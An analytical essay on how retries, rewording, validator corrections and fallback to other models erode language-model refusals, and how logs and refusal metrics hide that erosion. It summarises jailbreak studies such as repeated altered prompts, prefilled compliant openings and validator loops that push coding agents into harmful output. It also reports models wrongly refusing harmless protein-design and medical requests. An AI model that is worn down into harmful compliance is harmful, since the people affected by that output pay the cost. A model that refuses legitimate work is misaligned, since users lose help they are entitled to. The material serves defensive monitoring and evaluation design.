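All of these forecasts depend on the test requests coming from the same distribution as the real ones. That would not hold if users adapted their requests to the model's replies or found new uses for the model. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about 1,000 times the size of the test, a much smaller increase than going from a few thousand test requests to billions of real ones.

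*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each, and estimates risk on 30% of them to predict the rest. The chance that at least one of R new requests has a p above a threshold is one minus F^R, where F is the share of requests below the threshold. If F is estimated by counting test requests, it is 100% for any threshold that none of them crossed, so the forecast is zero. Extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues avoids this but requires a stronger assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly objects that OpenAI's deployment simulations lose resolution when an event is rare enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself so that extreme-value forecasts of its failures become more accurate.

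Retries raise these risks further. When p is small, a forecast based on single answers can be too low by a factor of up to k. Suppose 100,000 requests each have a p of one in a million. The chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% with one attempt per request and 33% with four. A forecast for a system with a harness should therefore start from the chance of compliance within the harness's full number of attempts, measured separately for each request.

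## Retries that change the conversation or the wording

Forecasts from repeated attempts mostly assume that each attempt at a request is a fresh draw with the same p, the chance that the model complies on that attempt. The landlord's harness fits this assumption, because it throws each refusal away and sends the original text again. Many harnesses send something different the second time. After the model declines to write the court notice, a harness could:

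- send the original request again and nothing else
- leave the refusal in the conversation and repeat the request below it
- add a correction message, such as a complaint that the letter has no subject line
- have another agent reword the request.

Only an identical retry is sure to have the same probability of compliance. If the model's refusal, or a comment on it, is in the context for the next attempt, the attempts are no longer independent. A reworded request may have a different probability of compliance.

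Suppose a model complies with a request 10% of the time on the first attempt. Four identical, independent attempts then have a 34% chance of producing at least one compliant answer. If the refusal stays in the conversation and lowers the chance of compliance to 2% on each later attempt, the overall chance falls to 15%. If a correction message instead raises the chance to 30% on each later attempt, the overall chance rises to 69%. A test that sends the request once would measure 10% in all three cases.

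Such an effect is hard to detect from the success rate of second attempts alone, because requests that a model has already refused are harder than average. A tester can avoid this problem by collecting first refusals and retrying each request twice, once with the refusal left in the conversation and once with it removed. The studies below come close to this comparison, but none makes it exactly.

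### When earlier text stays in the conversation

A visible refusal could raise or lower p. The conversation now shows the assistant declining this request, so another refusal may be the most likely continuation. But the model may offer a compromise when asked again.

The door-in-the-face sales technique opens with an excessive demand so that the real one looks modest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tests it on nine models, with 60 small requests and ten repetitions in each condition. When the conversation already contained a refusal of an unrelated request, seven models complied with the small request less often than when that request opened the conversation, while the two largest Claude Opus models complied more often. When the refused request was a larger version of the small one, all nine models complied more often than after an unrelated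 refusal.

A harness that repeats the same request may get only the penalty for the earlier refusal, because it doesn't offer the concession that a milder request would, which might raise compliance. But some of the penalty may have nothing to do with refusals, since compliance also fell on all nine models when the model had answered the earlier question. The experiment didn't include an unrelated, harmless earlier question, so it can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of a change of subject.

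A reasoning model is less likely to reverse a refusal when a retry keeps the old reasoning than when it generates new reasoning. For some prompts in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, the reasoning almost entirely determined whether the model refused, so regenerating only the answer would hardly ever change the outcome.

Keeping part of a compliant answer in the conversation is probably riskier than keeping a refusal. A harness could do this by asking the model to continue an answer that a classifier had stopped midway. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) gave five open models the first few words of a compliant answer to each harmful request. The models went on to produce harmful content 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% or less when they were given only the request. Anthropic's advice to discard such fragments therefore makes sense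 for safety as well as tidiness.

### When the harness asks for a correction

Validator error messages usually concern form. If a model refuses to write a letter and the validator returns an error about a missing subject line, the validator is handling the refusal as a badly written letter, and the obvious fix is to write the letter.

In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built coding tasks that a model could complete only by supplying harmful material, because an automatic check rejected anything milder. They classified 600 runs from each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

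Some models first tried a compromise, such as doing the harmless part of the job or supplying a harmless substitute. These compromises rarely passed the check, and the models then complied fully, refused outright or deflected by explaining how to finish the task instead of doing it. Full compliance was the most common outcome overall, and outright refusal was rare. Deflection could pass a superficial check, but a stricter one pushed the same models back towards compliance. The stricter check removed the models' harmless ways of finishing, although engineers normally regard a stricter validator as an improvement.

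Wu and colleagues also took 100 cases in which the model had complied and asked for the same material directly, without the surrounding files and error messages. The model refused 74 of these requests. The setting clearly mattered a lot, but the comparison removed the files along with the error messages, so it can't isolate the effect of the messages. Using only cases in which the model had complied also exaggerates the contrast, since some of that compliance was probably due to chance.

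Repeated correction did not always increase compliance. Four models did three of the tasks in two settings. In one, they responded once to a prompt containing the files and an error message. In the other, they worked as agents that could run the program and revise their work any number of times.

| Model | Harmful completion, single response | Harmful completion, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 92% |
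| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 97% | 74% |

The agents also discovered what the task required gradually instead of all at once, so the columns differ in more than the number of corrections. Still, the table gives reason not to assume that feedback affects every model the same way. The effect of a safety reminder also varied. An added instruction to check requests for harm cut Claude's rate to 23% in the single-response version, but the rate was back at 92% when Claude worked as an agent. Developers who rely on such an instruction should test it with the model running as an agent.

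All of these rates are high because Wu and colleagues selected tasks that produce the failure. They say the results don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. Most validators check for something like a subject line, which a harmless letter can also have. The landlord's model could have satisfied its validator with an ordinary letter about the unpaid rent.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of malicious software that automatically asked a model again, with feedback, when its output failed a check. The retries mostly followed coding mistakes with the smaller of two open OpenAI models, but mostly followed refusals with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. On two tasks, the larger model often needed several attempts to produce usable output.

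On one of the two tasks, all ten runs eventually succeeded, so the loop overcame every refusal. On the other, only seven of 30 runs succeeded, and in a case study the model refused every follow-up request. Raz and colleagues were testing whether the prototype worked, so their results don't show whether the feedback was more effective than simply asking again.

### Random changes to the wording

In the best-known experiment on altered wording, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (December 2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent 159 harmful requests to eight models, up to 10,000 times each. Every attempt made small random changes to the surface of the text, regardless of the request's topic or the model's earlier replies. They stopped when an attempt succeeded, and people reviewed every answer that the automated judge flagged.

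GPT-4o eventually gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. The lowest figure was 50%, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With one unchanged attempt per request, the rates were 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. Much of the increase came early, and Claude had reached 41% after 100 attempts. A later version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports that the method also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

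Hughes and colleagues described the growth with a formula,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the share of requests still refused, so the formula then behaves like the power law for that share. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the success rate on text requests after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates.

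A side experiment in the same paper is closer to what an ordinary harness does. It sent each request unaltered 500 times at a temperature of 1. With altered wording, 500 attempts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered requests. The unaltered rate was therefore roughly 3% to 19%. The models are old, but these are among the few published figures for sending commercial models the same harmful text hundreds of times. A harness that retries only two or three times should succeed on far fewer than 19% of requests, at least when they are as plainly harmful as these.

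Hughes and colleagues then took wordings that had worked and resent each one 100 times. On text requests, the wordings worked again only about 30% of the time on average, from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Compliance was still not certain, but 30% is a very high p for a request that the model nearly always refuses in its original form. If a harness saved and reused successful wordings, later users would start from that higher p.

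Temperature affects reworded retries much less than identical ones. At a temperature of zero, resending the original text 500 times barely improved on asking once. Rewording still worked, though success rates were lower than at a temperature of 1, by between 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At zero, a given wording tended to succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time, so each new wording gave the request another chance to succeed. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to stop retries from changing a refusal therefore gets little protection if the harness also rewords the request.

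### New wordings and new answers to one wording

Biroli gives a way to count both kinds of attempt. If a harness tries N wordings of a request and samples M answers to each, the chance of at least one compliant answer is

1 − [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N

where p now varies from one wording to another. Suppose that half of all wordings have a p of 20% and the other half have a p of zero. Four answers to one randomly chosen wording succeed 30% of the time, and one answer to each of four wordings succeeds 34% of the time. With 18 attempts, the arrangement matters much more:

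| How the harness uses 18 attempts | Chance of at least one compliant answer |
|---|---|
| 18 answers to one wording | 49% |
| Three answers to each of six wordings | 81% |
| One answer to each of 18 wordings | 85% |

More answers to one wording can't help if that wording has a p of zero.

The middle row resembles the case where a job scheduler restarts the landlord's agent up to five times. Each run may reach the sensitive step with different material in its context, which acts like a new wording. Restarts can then be more dangerous than the same number of retries within a run, even though the harness doesn't deliberately reword anything. If every run presents the same text, the first row applies instead.

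The number of answers worth sampling for one wording depends on the model. In Biroli's theory, each request has a ceiling that p can't exceed under any wording, and extra answers to the same wording bring diminishing returns once their number approaches one divided by that ceiling. The fitted values put this point at about two answers for Llama 3.1 8B, six to nine for two Qwen 2.5 models and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. For a harness that makes three or four attempts, new answers are therefore nearly as effective as new wordings with the Qwen and Gemma models, but not with Llama. These estimates come from open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the "wordings" were random noise added to the model's numerical representation of the prompt.

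New wordings have this advantage only over repeated attempts with a typical altered wording. The original wording may have a higher p than most altered versions, especially if the changes make the request harder to understand. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence of this from 25 attempts at each of 450 harmful prompts. When the models always chose the likeliest token, random changes to the prompt raised success by up to 11 to 21 percentage points for several safety-trained model families. When the models sampled normally, the changes tended to lower success, although one type still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3.

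Vega and colleagues tested mostly small open models and counted a prompt as a success only if the share of compliant answers passed a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each type of change to limit the judge's errors. Hughes and colleagues required only one harmful answer for a success, used larger commercial models and made 20 times as many attempts in their comparison. Any of these differences could explain why the two studies disagree. The studies therefore leave open whether random changes would raise or lower the total chance of compliance for a harness that makes only a few attempts.

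Neither study covers rewording in response to a refusal, as when a router agent reads why a specialist declined and then rephrases the question. Biroli's theory covers wordings drawn at random and excludes such cases, because each wording depends on the last reply. The nearest evidence comes from an automated attack that Coalson and Hong tested, in which a second model revises the request after seeing each reply. It succeeded on 11% to 32% of requests across five open models, compared with 1% to 2.5% when the researchers asked once in plain words. Both the attacking model and a router look for a version of the request that gets an answer, but the attacking model was trying to get past the refusal, which a router normally isn't, so these rates are probably too high for a router.

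### Training a model to withstand many attempts

Coalson and Hong mainly study a training method that makes refusals harder to wear down. They argue that current models are "fail-open", meaning that one partial failure can turn a refusal into compliance. In the models they examined, refusal depended heavily on a single direction in the model's internal activity. When they removed it, 52% to 93% of harmful requests succeeded on average, depending on the model.

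Their "fail-closed" training finds this direction, blocks it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the direction the retrained model relies on, blocks both directions and trains again, for up to ten rounds. This is meant to keep the model refusing when a prompt suppresses some of these directions but not all of them. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to its original answers.

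Coalson and Hong then attacked the trained models with the method of Hughes and colleagues, making up to 7,200 attempts per request. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests with Llama 2-7B, compared with 98% without the training, and on 12% with Gemma 2-2B, compared with 82%. Most of the remaining successes came early. On Llama, the rate reached 8.4% after 1,200 attempts, and the other 6,000 added less than six points. Fail-closed training led to a lower success rate than four rival methods on Llama, but two of those methods did better on Gemma, with rates of 8% and 10%.

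Both models are small and several generations old. The results are encouraging for ordinary retry loops but don't measure them directly, because the attack changed the wording on every attempt. A model that refuses thousands of altered versions of a request probably also has a low p for the original text, but measuring that p would require resending the text many times.

The training also made both models refuse harmless requests more often. On a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, Llama 2-7B answered 72% before training and 46% afterwards. Gemma's drop was smaller, from 98% to 88%. The extra mistaken refusals give developers a good reason to turn on retries, which would undo some of the protection.

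## Wrongly refused requests and fallback to another model

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's agent for the maximum dose of a sedative, and the model declines because the question could also come from someone planning an overdose. The hospital would want its harness to ask again. The general argument for retrying refusals goes like this:

1. Models refuse some harmless requests by mistake.
2. A wrongly refused request has a higher p (the chance that one attempt complies) than a rightly refused one.
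3. So a few retries will recover mostly legitimate work.

The conclusion also requires that harmful requests don't greatly outnumber the mistakes, which depends on who uses the product.

### What three retries recover

If a retry gets an answer with probability p, and p is 0.6 for harmless requests and 0.05 for harmful ones, three retries get an answer to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, of the harmless requests and 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the harmful ones. If 100 of 1,000 requests that a model has refused once are harmful, the harness ends up with 842 useful answers and 14 harmful ones. If 900 are harmful, it gets 94 useful answers and 128 harmful ones.

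In practice the two groups will overlap, because some harmless requests look dangerous and some harmful ones look innocent. Suppose half of the harmless requests have a p of only 0.05, and a fifth of the harmful ones have a p of 0.6. Three retries would recover 54% of the harmless requests and 30% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful share of refused requests | Harmful share of the answers recovered, no overlap | Same, with overlap |
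|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 13% | 36% |
| 90% | 58% | 83% |

If p had the same distribution in both groups, retrying would produce more answers without favouring the harmless requests at all.

Even if the argument for retrying is right, it supports a budget of only one or two retries. With no overlap, the first retry recovers 60% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones. The third adds 9.6 and 4.5 percentage points. A fourth would add 3.8 and 4.3, recovering a larger share of the harmful requests than of the harmless ones. After 17 retries, as many as the landlord's agent could make with a job scheduler restarting it, the model would have answered nearly all the harmless requests and 58% of the harmful ones.

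A harmful answer may also do much more damage than a useful one does good. In the best case in the table, the harness gets 59 useful answers for each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a rude letter, but not if it is help with a weapon. The trade-off hardly arises in capability tests, which Inspect's retry option is designed for, because the harmful answers stay in the laboratory.

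### How often models refuse harmless requests

There is plenty of evidence that models refuse harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports tests of six commercial models, run in August 2026 on several sets of safe prompts that look dangerous. On XSTest, a set from 2023, the models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts. On the newer FalseReject, the rates ranged from 15% for Gemini 3 Flash to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5 itself refused 16%, and its classifier stopped another 13%.

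The rates can be far higher in a specialist field. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks. Each task had three versions, one involving a harmless human protein and two involving proteins from increasingly dangerous sources. Each model received every prompt five times. On the harmless version, Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 77% and GPT-5.5 58%, while 13 models refused 6% or less. The two Opus versions before 4.7 refused about 33%. All three Opus versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous version, so 4.7's extra refusals on the harmless one brought no improvement there.

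Refusals in ordinary use are harder to measure. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the model's new safeguards, a figure that includes correct refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would catch harmless requests. In an early example from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Fable 5 passed the question "What is protein?" to a less capable model. Two days after the launch, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

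Technical work triggered the safeguards at a much higher rate than that average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. The testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

The argument for retrying depends on the share of refusals that are mistakes, which none of these figures measures. That share depends heavily on how many requests are harmful. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it refuses 95 of them and 99 harmless ones, so about half of its refusals are mistakes. If 1,000 are harmful, only about 9% of its refusals are mistakes. The operators of a hospital system and a public chatbot could therefore reach opposite conclusions about retrying, even if both use the same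 model.

### Wrong refusals often repeat

There is much weaker evidence that wrongly refused requests have a high p. The August 2026 screening took prompts that a model had refused, excluding those from the harmful sets, and sent each one four more times. If p were 0.6 for all of them, about 84% would have produced a mixture of refusals and answers. Only 1.9% (GPT-5.6 sol) to 15% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) did.

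These shares depend on how the researchers count answers on which the two judges disagree. Under the most permissive rule, they rise to between 22% and 34%, still far below 84%.

In a follow-up, Haiku 4.5 responded ten times to each of 150 refused prompts, which gives a rough estimate of p. Most of the prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Of those, the ones with mixed results got an answer 28% of the time, and the rest 2.3% of the time. Since 11% of Haiku's refused prompts had mixed results, these rates imply an average p of about 5%, the value assumed above for harmful requests. Three retries would recover about 13% of these refusals instead of 94%.

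That estimate comes from prompts in test sets written to provoke refusals. Some of the prompts were controversial, so the refusals weren't all clear mistakes. An ordinary question from a nurse may well have a higher p. The experiment also didn't resend the harmful prompts, so it can't show whether their p was lower still. But the results give little reason to expect that a few retries would get most wrongly refused requests answered.

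The biology results are similar. Weidener and colleagues compared 703 pairs of answers, each pair containing Claude Opus 4.5's and Opus 4.6's answers to the same prompt. The two versions disagreed about whether to refuse in only six pairs. If p had been well away from zero and one for many prompts, chance alone would have produced far more disagreement. So although both versions wrongly refused about a third of the harmless prompts, retrying would have corrected almost none of those refusals. The judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models to safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a filter with a few fixed messages.

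Changing the request can work much better than repeating it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the researchers took 265 requests for usable content that a model had refused at least once and rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model never refused 263 of the rewritten requests in four attempts. This only helps users who wanted to understand the topic, because an explanation can't replace a script or a finished letter. The user can best judge whether an explanation is enough, which is a reason to show them the refusal instead of retrying without telling them.

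### What a chain of models refuses

A harness can also use fallback, which means sending the refused request to a different model. This can correct a mistake that the original model makes every time, as long as the other model doesn't make it too.

A chain of models refuses a request only if every model in it refuses. The chance that the chain refuses a given request is the product of each model's chance of refusing it, so adding a model never makes the chain refuse more often. Adding one reduces refusals more when the models refuse different requests. If two models each refuse half of all requests, the chain refuses half of them if both models refuse the same ones, and none if the models have no refusals in common.

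The figures from Weidener and colleagues show how often a chain that starts with Claude Opus 4.7 might refuse. Besides the three versions of each task, they tested 15 plainly harmful requests that any well-designed model should refuse. Opus 4.7 refused all of these and every task in the most dangerous tier, so in those columns the chain refuses as often as its second model. In the harmless column, the chain refuses at most as often as the second model, because Opus 4.7 answers some of those prompts itself.

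| Second model | Harmless tasks refused | Most dangerous tier refused | Plainly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | up to 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | up to 3% | 82% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | up to 4% | 17% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | up to 4% | 42% | 11% |
| Mistral Large 3 | up to 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Falling back to Opus 4.6 more than halves the mistaken refusals without any loss in the other two columns. Falling back to Grok 4.20 removes nearly all of them, and the chain still refuses every plainly harmful request. It answers some tasks in the most dangerous tier, but those prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. Opus 4.7's refusals have almost no effect when Mistral Large 3 is the second model.

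Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini differ little on the harmless tasks, but on plainly harmful requests, one chain refuses everything and the other refuses about one in nine.

### Anthropic's fallback

Anthropic offers fallback in its API, the interface through which programs call its models. Only a classifier refusal triggers it. If the requested model is overloaded or the caller has reached a rate limit, the API returns the error without trying another model. A written refusal doesn't trigger fallback either, so this feature would not have got the landlord a court notice.

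By default, Anthropic chooses the next model according to the policy category the classifier reports. The categories cover cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, plus a general one for other harms. Reasoning extraction has no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt.

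Developers can instead name up to three fallback models from a permitted list. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 can fall back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8. Opus 5 can fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. All of these fallbacks are Anthropic's own models. If every model in the chain refuses, the caller gets the last model's refusal.

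Anthropic uses this design because it sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do. It considers Fable 5's class of models skilled enough in hacking and biology to give an attacker real help that other sources could not. Fable 5's classifiers therefore cover a broad area, including most biology and chemistry at launch, and flagged requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. A request that these classifiers block may be too risky for Fable 5 but acceptable for a weaker model. This approach is reasonable as long as the fallback model is less able to do harm and has suitable safeguards of its own.

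After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic keeps a record of which model answered for about an hour. Later requests in that conversation normally go straight to that model if they also have fallback turned on. The stated purpose is to avoid paying for an attempt that would predictably fail again. This also gives the harness fewer chances to get a different decision from the stronger model, but it sends harmless follow-up questions to the weaker one. The record is tied to the start of the conversation, so a harness that starts a new conversation would presumably reach the stronger model again. When several agents work together, only the agent whose request was refused switches models, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026).

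When a program receives the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, the classifier may stop the answer partway through. The fallback model then continues from the text already written. Coalson and Hong found that small open models became much more likely to produce harmful content when they started from the first words of a compliant answer. Opus 4.8 is a far stronger model and may not share this weakness, but it is still continuing an answer instead of deciding afresh how to respond to the request. If the program asks for the whole answer at once, Anthropic leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts from the original request.

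### Charging for refusals

Anthropic also charges for some refusals to discourage repeated attempts. At the beginning of June 2026, it stopped charging for refusals that arrive before the model has written anything. It later brought the charge back for such refusals in biology, reasoning extraction and help with competing models. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It chose these categories because, as of September 2026, it measures few mistaken refusals in them. Refusals before any output remain free in cybersecurity, in the general category and when the classifier assigns no category. If the classifier stops an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written.

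The charge is small for a short prompt. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 400 tokens costs less than half a cent, and 10,000 of them cost about $40. An agent that resends a conversation of 100,000 tokens pays about a dollar for each refusal, before any caching discount. An engineer may notice a runaway retry loop from the charges, but they would hardly deter someone who wanted to send one short request a few hundred times. Every refusal also counts against the caller's rate limit, whether or not Anthropic charges for it, and this may limit retries of short prompts more than the charge does.

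Moving a long conversation to a new model normally costs extra, because the new model must process and store all the earlier text. Anthropic refunds this extra cost if the developer resends the unchanged request to a permitted model within five minutes. The refund makes the approved route cheaper, but developers can still retry in other ways. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, which covers the same scheme on Amazon's cloud service, confirms that a retry can succeed without the refund. A developer's own code can also send the refused request to any other company's model the developer can use.

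### Fallback to a model the operator chooses

In LiteLLM, the operator sets up this kind of switch by writing a short rule that names a model and the models to try after it. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate rules for content-policy errors, for prompts that are too long and for all other errors. Its example of a content-policy rule sends requests blocked by Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to Claude Opus 5.

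Because LiteLLM translates different providers' blocks into a single content-policy error, one fallback rule can cover many providers. But the rule depends on which model returned the error, not why, so a request blocked as sexual content would follow the same route as one blocked as violent. With Anthropic's default routing, the category determines whether the request goes to another model, and to which one.

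The rule responds only to errors, so it misses written refusals and any classifier refusal that arrives as a successful response.

LiteLLM skips any fallback model that the caller could not have used directly, or that would take the caller over certain spending limits. If no model is left, the caller gets the original error. Operators can turn off both checks, or turn off fallback for particular requests or users. The checks cover only permission and spending, so choosing a model with suitable safeguards is up to the operator. An operator could also use the permission check for safety, by giving each group of users access only to models whose refusals the operator has tested.

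LiteLLM describes fallback as a way to move from a failing model to a healthy backup, which helps explain the design. This suits a crashed server, but a model that refuses to forge a court notice hasn't failed. LiteLLM suggests testing a content-policy rule with a request that the original provider rejects. This is a sensible way to confirm the switch, but an operator who counts any answer as a pass will tend to end up with the most permissive model available.

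### When fallback keeps the original judgement

Fallback is consistent with the original refusal when the refusal depended on the model's abilities. If a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering a biology question because its knowledge of the subject is too advanced, a less capable model can answer without defeating the purpose of the block. But forging the court notice takes little skill, so a weaker model could do it just as well, and passing that request on replaces the first model's judgement with the second's.

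The argument from ability is less secure when an agent switches models mid-task. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes this happening on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 classed science questions as biology or cybersecurity and the run continued with Opus 4.8. The conversation may still contain the stronger model's plans and results, so the combined run could achieve more than the weaker model could alone, and safeguards designed for the weaker model might be too loose.

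Another company's model may give an independent opinion, as Grok 4.20 would in the biology example, and may still refuse the requests that matter most, so using one doesn't automatically discard the first judgement. But the first refusal is pointless if the operator picks the second model because it answers what the first one refuses, or uses a long chain in which only the last model is permissive.

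An operator can check this before turning fallback on by sending the proposed second model a set of requests that the chain should refuse. One attempt at each is too few, for the same reasons that apply to a single model. If the second model complies with some of the requests, the operator can choose a different model or let refusals in those categories stand, as Anthropic does for reasoning extraction.

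## Why logs and refusal rates can hide the retries

Operators usually watch a system's refusals through a log of final answers and a refusal rate. Retries can make both misleading.

Suppose a harness receives 1,000 requests and tries each one up to four times, and the chance p that an attempt complies is 0.2 for every request.

| Attempt | Requests sent | Complied | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
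| Second | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Third | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| Fourth | 512 | 102 | 410 |
| Total | 2,952 | 590 | 2,362 |

The model refuses 80% of attempts, but the system refuses only 41% of requests. A log of final answers has 1,000 entries, 590 completions and 410 refusals. It leaves out the other 1,952 attempts, all refusals. About two thirds of the completions (390 of 590) came after at least one refusal, but in the log they look the same as the rest. A model that complied with 59% of requests on the first attempt, with no retries, would produce the same log.

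Tracking the refusal rate per attempt doesn't solve the problem. In this example it is 80% with or without retries, so turning retries on changes only the number of calls on the chart. When p varies between requests, the rate can even rise while the system becomes more compliant. Suppose p is zero for half of the requests and 0.4 for the other half, which still averages 0.2. Allowing four attempts instead of one cuts the share of requests refused from 80% to 56%, but raises the share of attempts refused from 80% to 86%, because the retries go mostly to requests that the model always refuses. Someone watching that chart would wrongly conclude that the model had become stricter.

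An operator therefore needs both rates and a way to connect each completion to the refusals before it. Whether an operator can do this depends on what the tools record. Some refusals are never saved and can't be recovered, but a team can still search months later for those that were recorded and never reviewed.

### Refusals that were never saved

The landlord's harness discarded each refusal after finding that it had no subject line. Any retry loop that overwrites each answer with the next also loses earlier refusals, unless the developer adds a line of code to save them.

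The agent's message history in the Pydantic AI framework also omits retries by the network transport, the provider's client library and a workflow engine, according to Pydantic. A developer can find them elsewhere, such as in a network trace or the workflow engine's own history. The omission rarely hides a retried refusal, because these layers seldom respond to one. But if a provider blocks a prompt with an error and one of these layers resends it successfully, the agent's history contains only the success.

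When a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic's fallback can leave out the partial text but still report its length in tokens. An auditor could learn that the first model had written 300 tokens before the classifier stopped it, but couldn't read them.

Inspect loses less because it keeps its own version of the output, including the reason the output stopped. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. A classifier refusal usually arrives as a successful response, so in a long test the raw exchange probably won't be saved unless the option to save every raw call is turned on.

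### Refusals that nobody looks at

A classifier refusal can be returned as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it even though the response is marked as a refusal. Anthropic recommends recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, with an alert on the gap between the two counts. A growing gap tells a product team that users are getting refusals that no other model has answered. But the alert can miss silent safety degradation, because the gap is zero when another model answers every refused request. The number of fallback answers is more informative for detecting that problem.

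The count of fallback answers can overstate how many refused requests were answered, because it includes later turns of a conversation that go straight to the fallback model without being refused. Suppose a system has 100 refusals, and a fallback model answers 60 of the refused requests plus 40 such later turns. Both counts are 100, but 40 refused requests went unanswered.

When an Anthropic request falls back to another model, the response lists each attempt with its model and token counts. In Anthropic's example, Claude Fable 5 reads 535 tokens and declines, then Claude Opus 4.8 reads 412 and writes 264. The main usage totals cover only Opus 4.8, so a dashboard built on them shows one ordinary call. A log can also record the wrong model. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, the opening message has already named the first model, and a log that copies the name from there will attribute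 the rest of the answer to that model even though another model wrote it.

Pydantic AI now keeps a similar list. When the framework switches models or repeats a model request, the response it accepts has a field called failed_attempts, which lists the model, duration, error and any token usage for each earlier attempt. If the landlord's agent had discarded its refusals through this mechanism, both refusals would be on the list attached to the court notice. The landlord still wouldn't see them unless the engineer wrote code to display or count them. An earlier version of Pydantic's documentation mentioned only the accepted response, so the list appears to be recent and older installations may lack it.

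When a validator rejects a refusal in Pydantic AI, the refusal normally stays in the message history, followed by the correction message. Pydantic labels such corrections with one of three causes: the answer failed validation, the developer's code triggered a retry, or the response contained nothing usable. None of these labels identifies a refusal, so although a search for retries will find the exchange, somebody has to read the text to learn that the model refused. Pydantic also suggests filtering out old failures when a later run reuses the history, to keep earlier mistakes out of the model's input. A team that does this should keep an unfiltered copy.

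### What Inspect counts as a refusal

An unhandled refusal usually scores zero, like any other failed task, but Inspect shows a running count of refusals during a test and can write a warning for each one. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the fail_on_refusal option, added in September 2026, which ends the test case with an error that names the model, its role in the test and the refusal category.

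UK AISI warns that, with Inspect's default settings, this option stops the evaluation at the first such error, so an evaluator who wants the remaining results must also allow failed cases. The option can be applied to only some models, so that a model that grades answers can refuse without ending the evaluation.

However, fail_on_refusal raises an error only after the agent has used up its retries, so it doesn't reveal a refusal that a retry overcame. An evaluator looking for silent safety degradation wants to find these cases, where refusal is followed by compliance. The refusal count and the warnings are better places to look, since both still work when fail_on_refusal is on. All three depend on the content-filter marker, so they normally miss refusals that the model writes itself.

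Refusal counts from different versions of Inspect may not be comparable. Certain refusals from OpenAI and Grok models used to make test cases fail with an error. UK AISI changed this between late August and early October 2026, and Inspect now counts them as content-filter stops. An evaluator who upgraded in that period could see more refusals from a model that hadn't changed.

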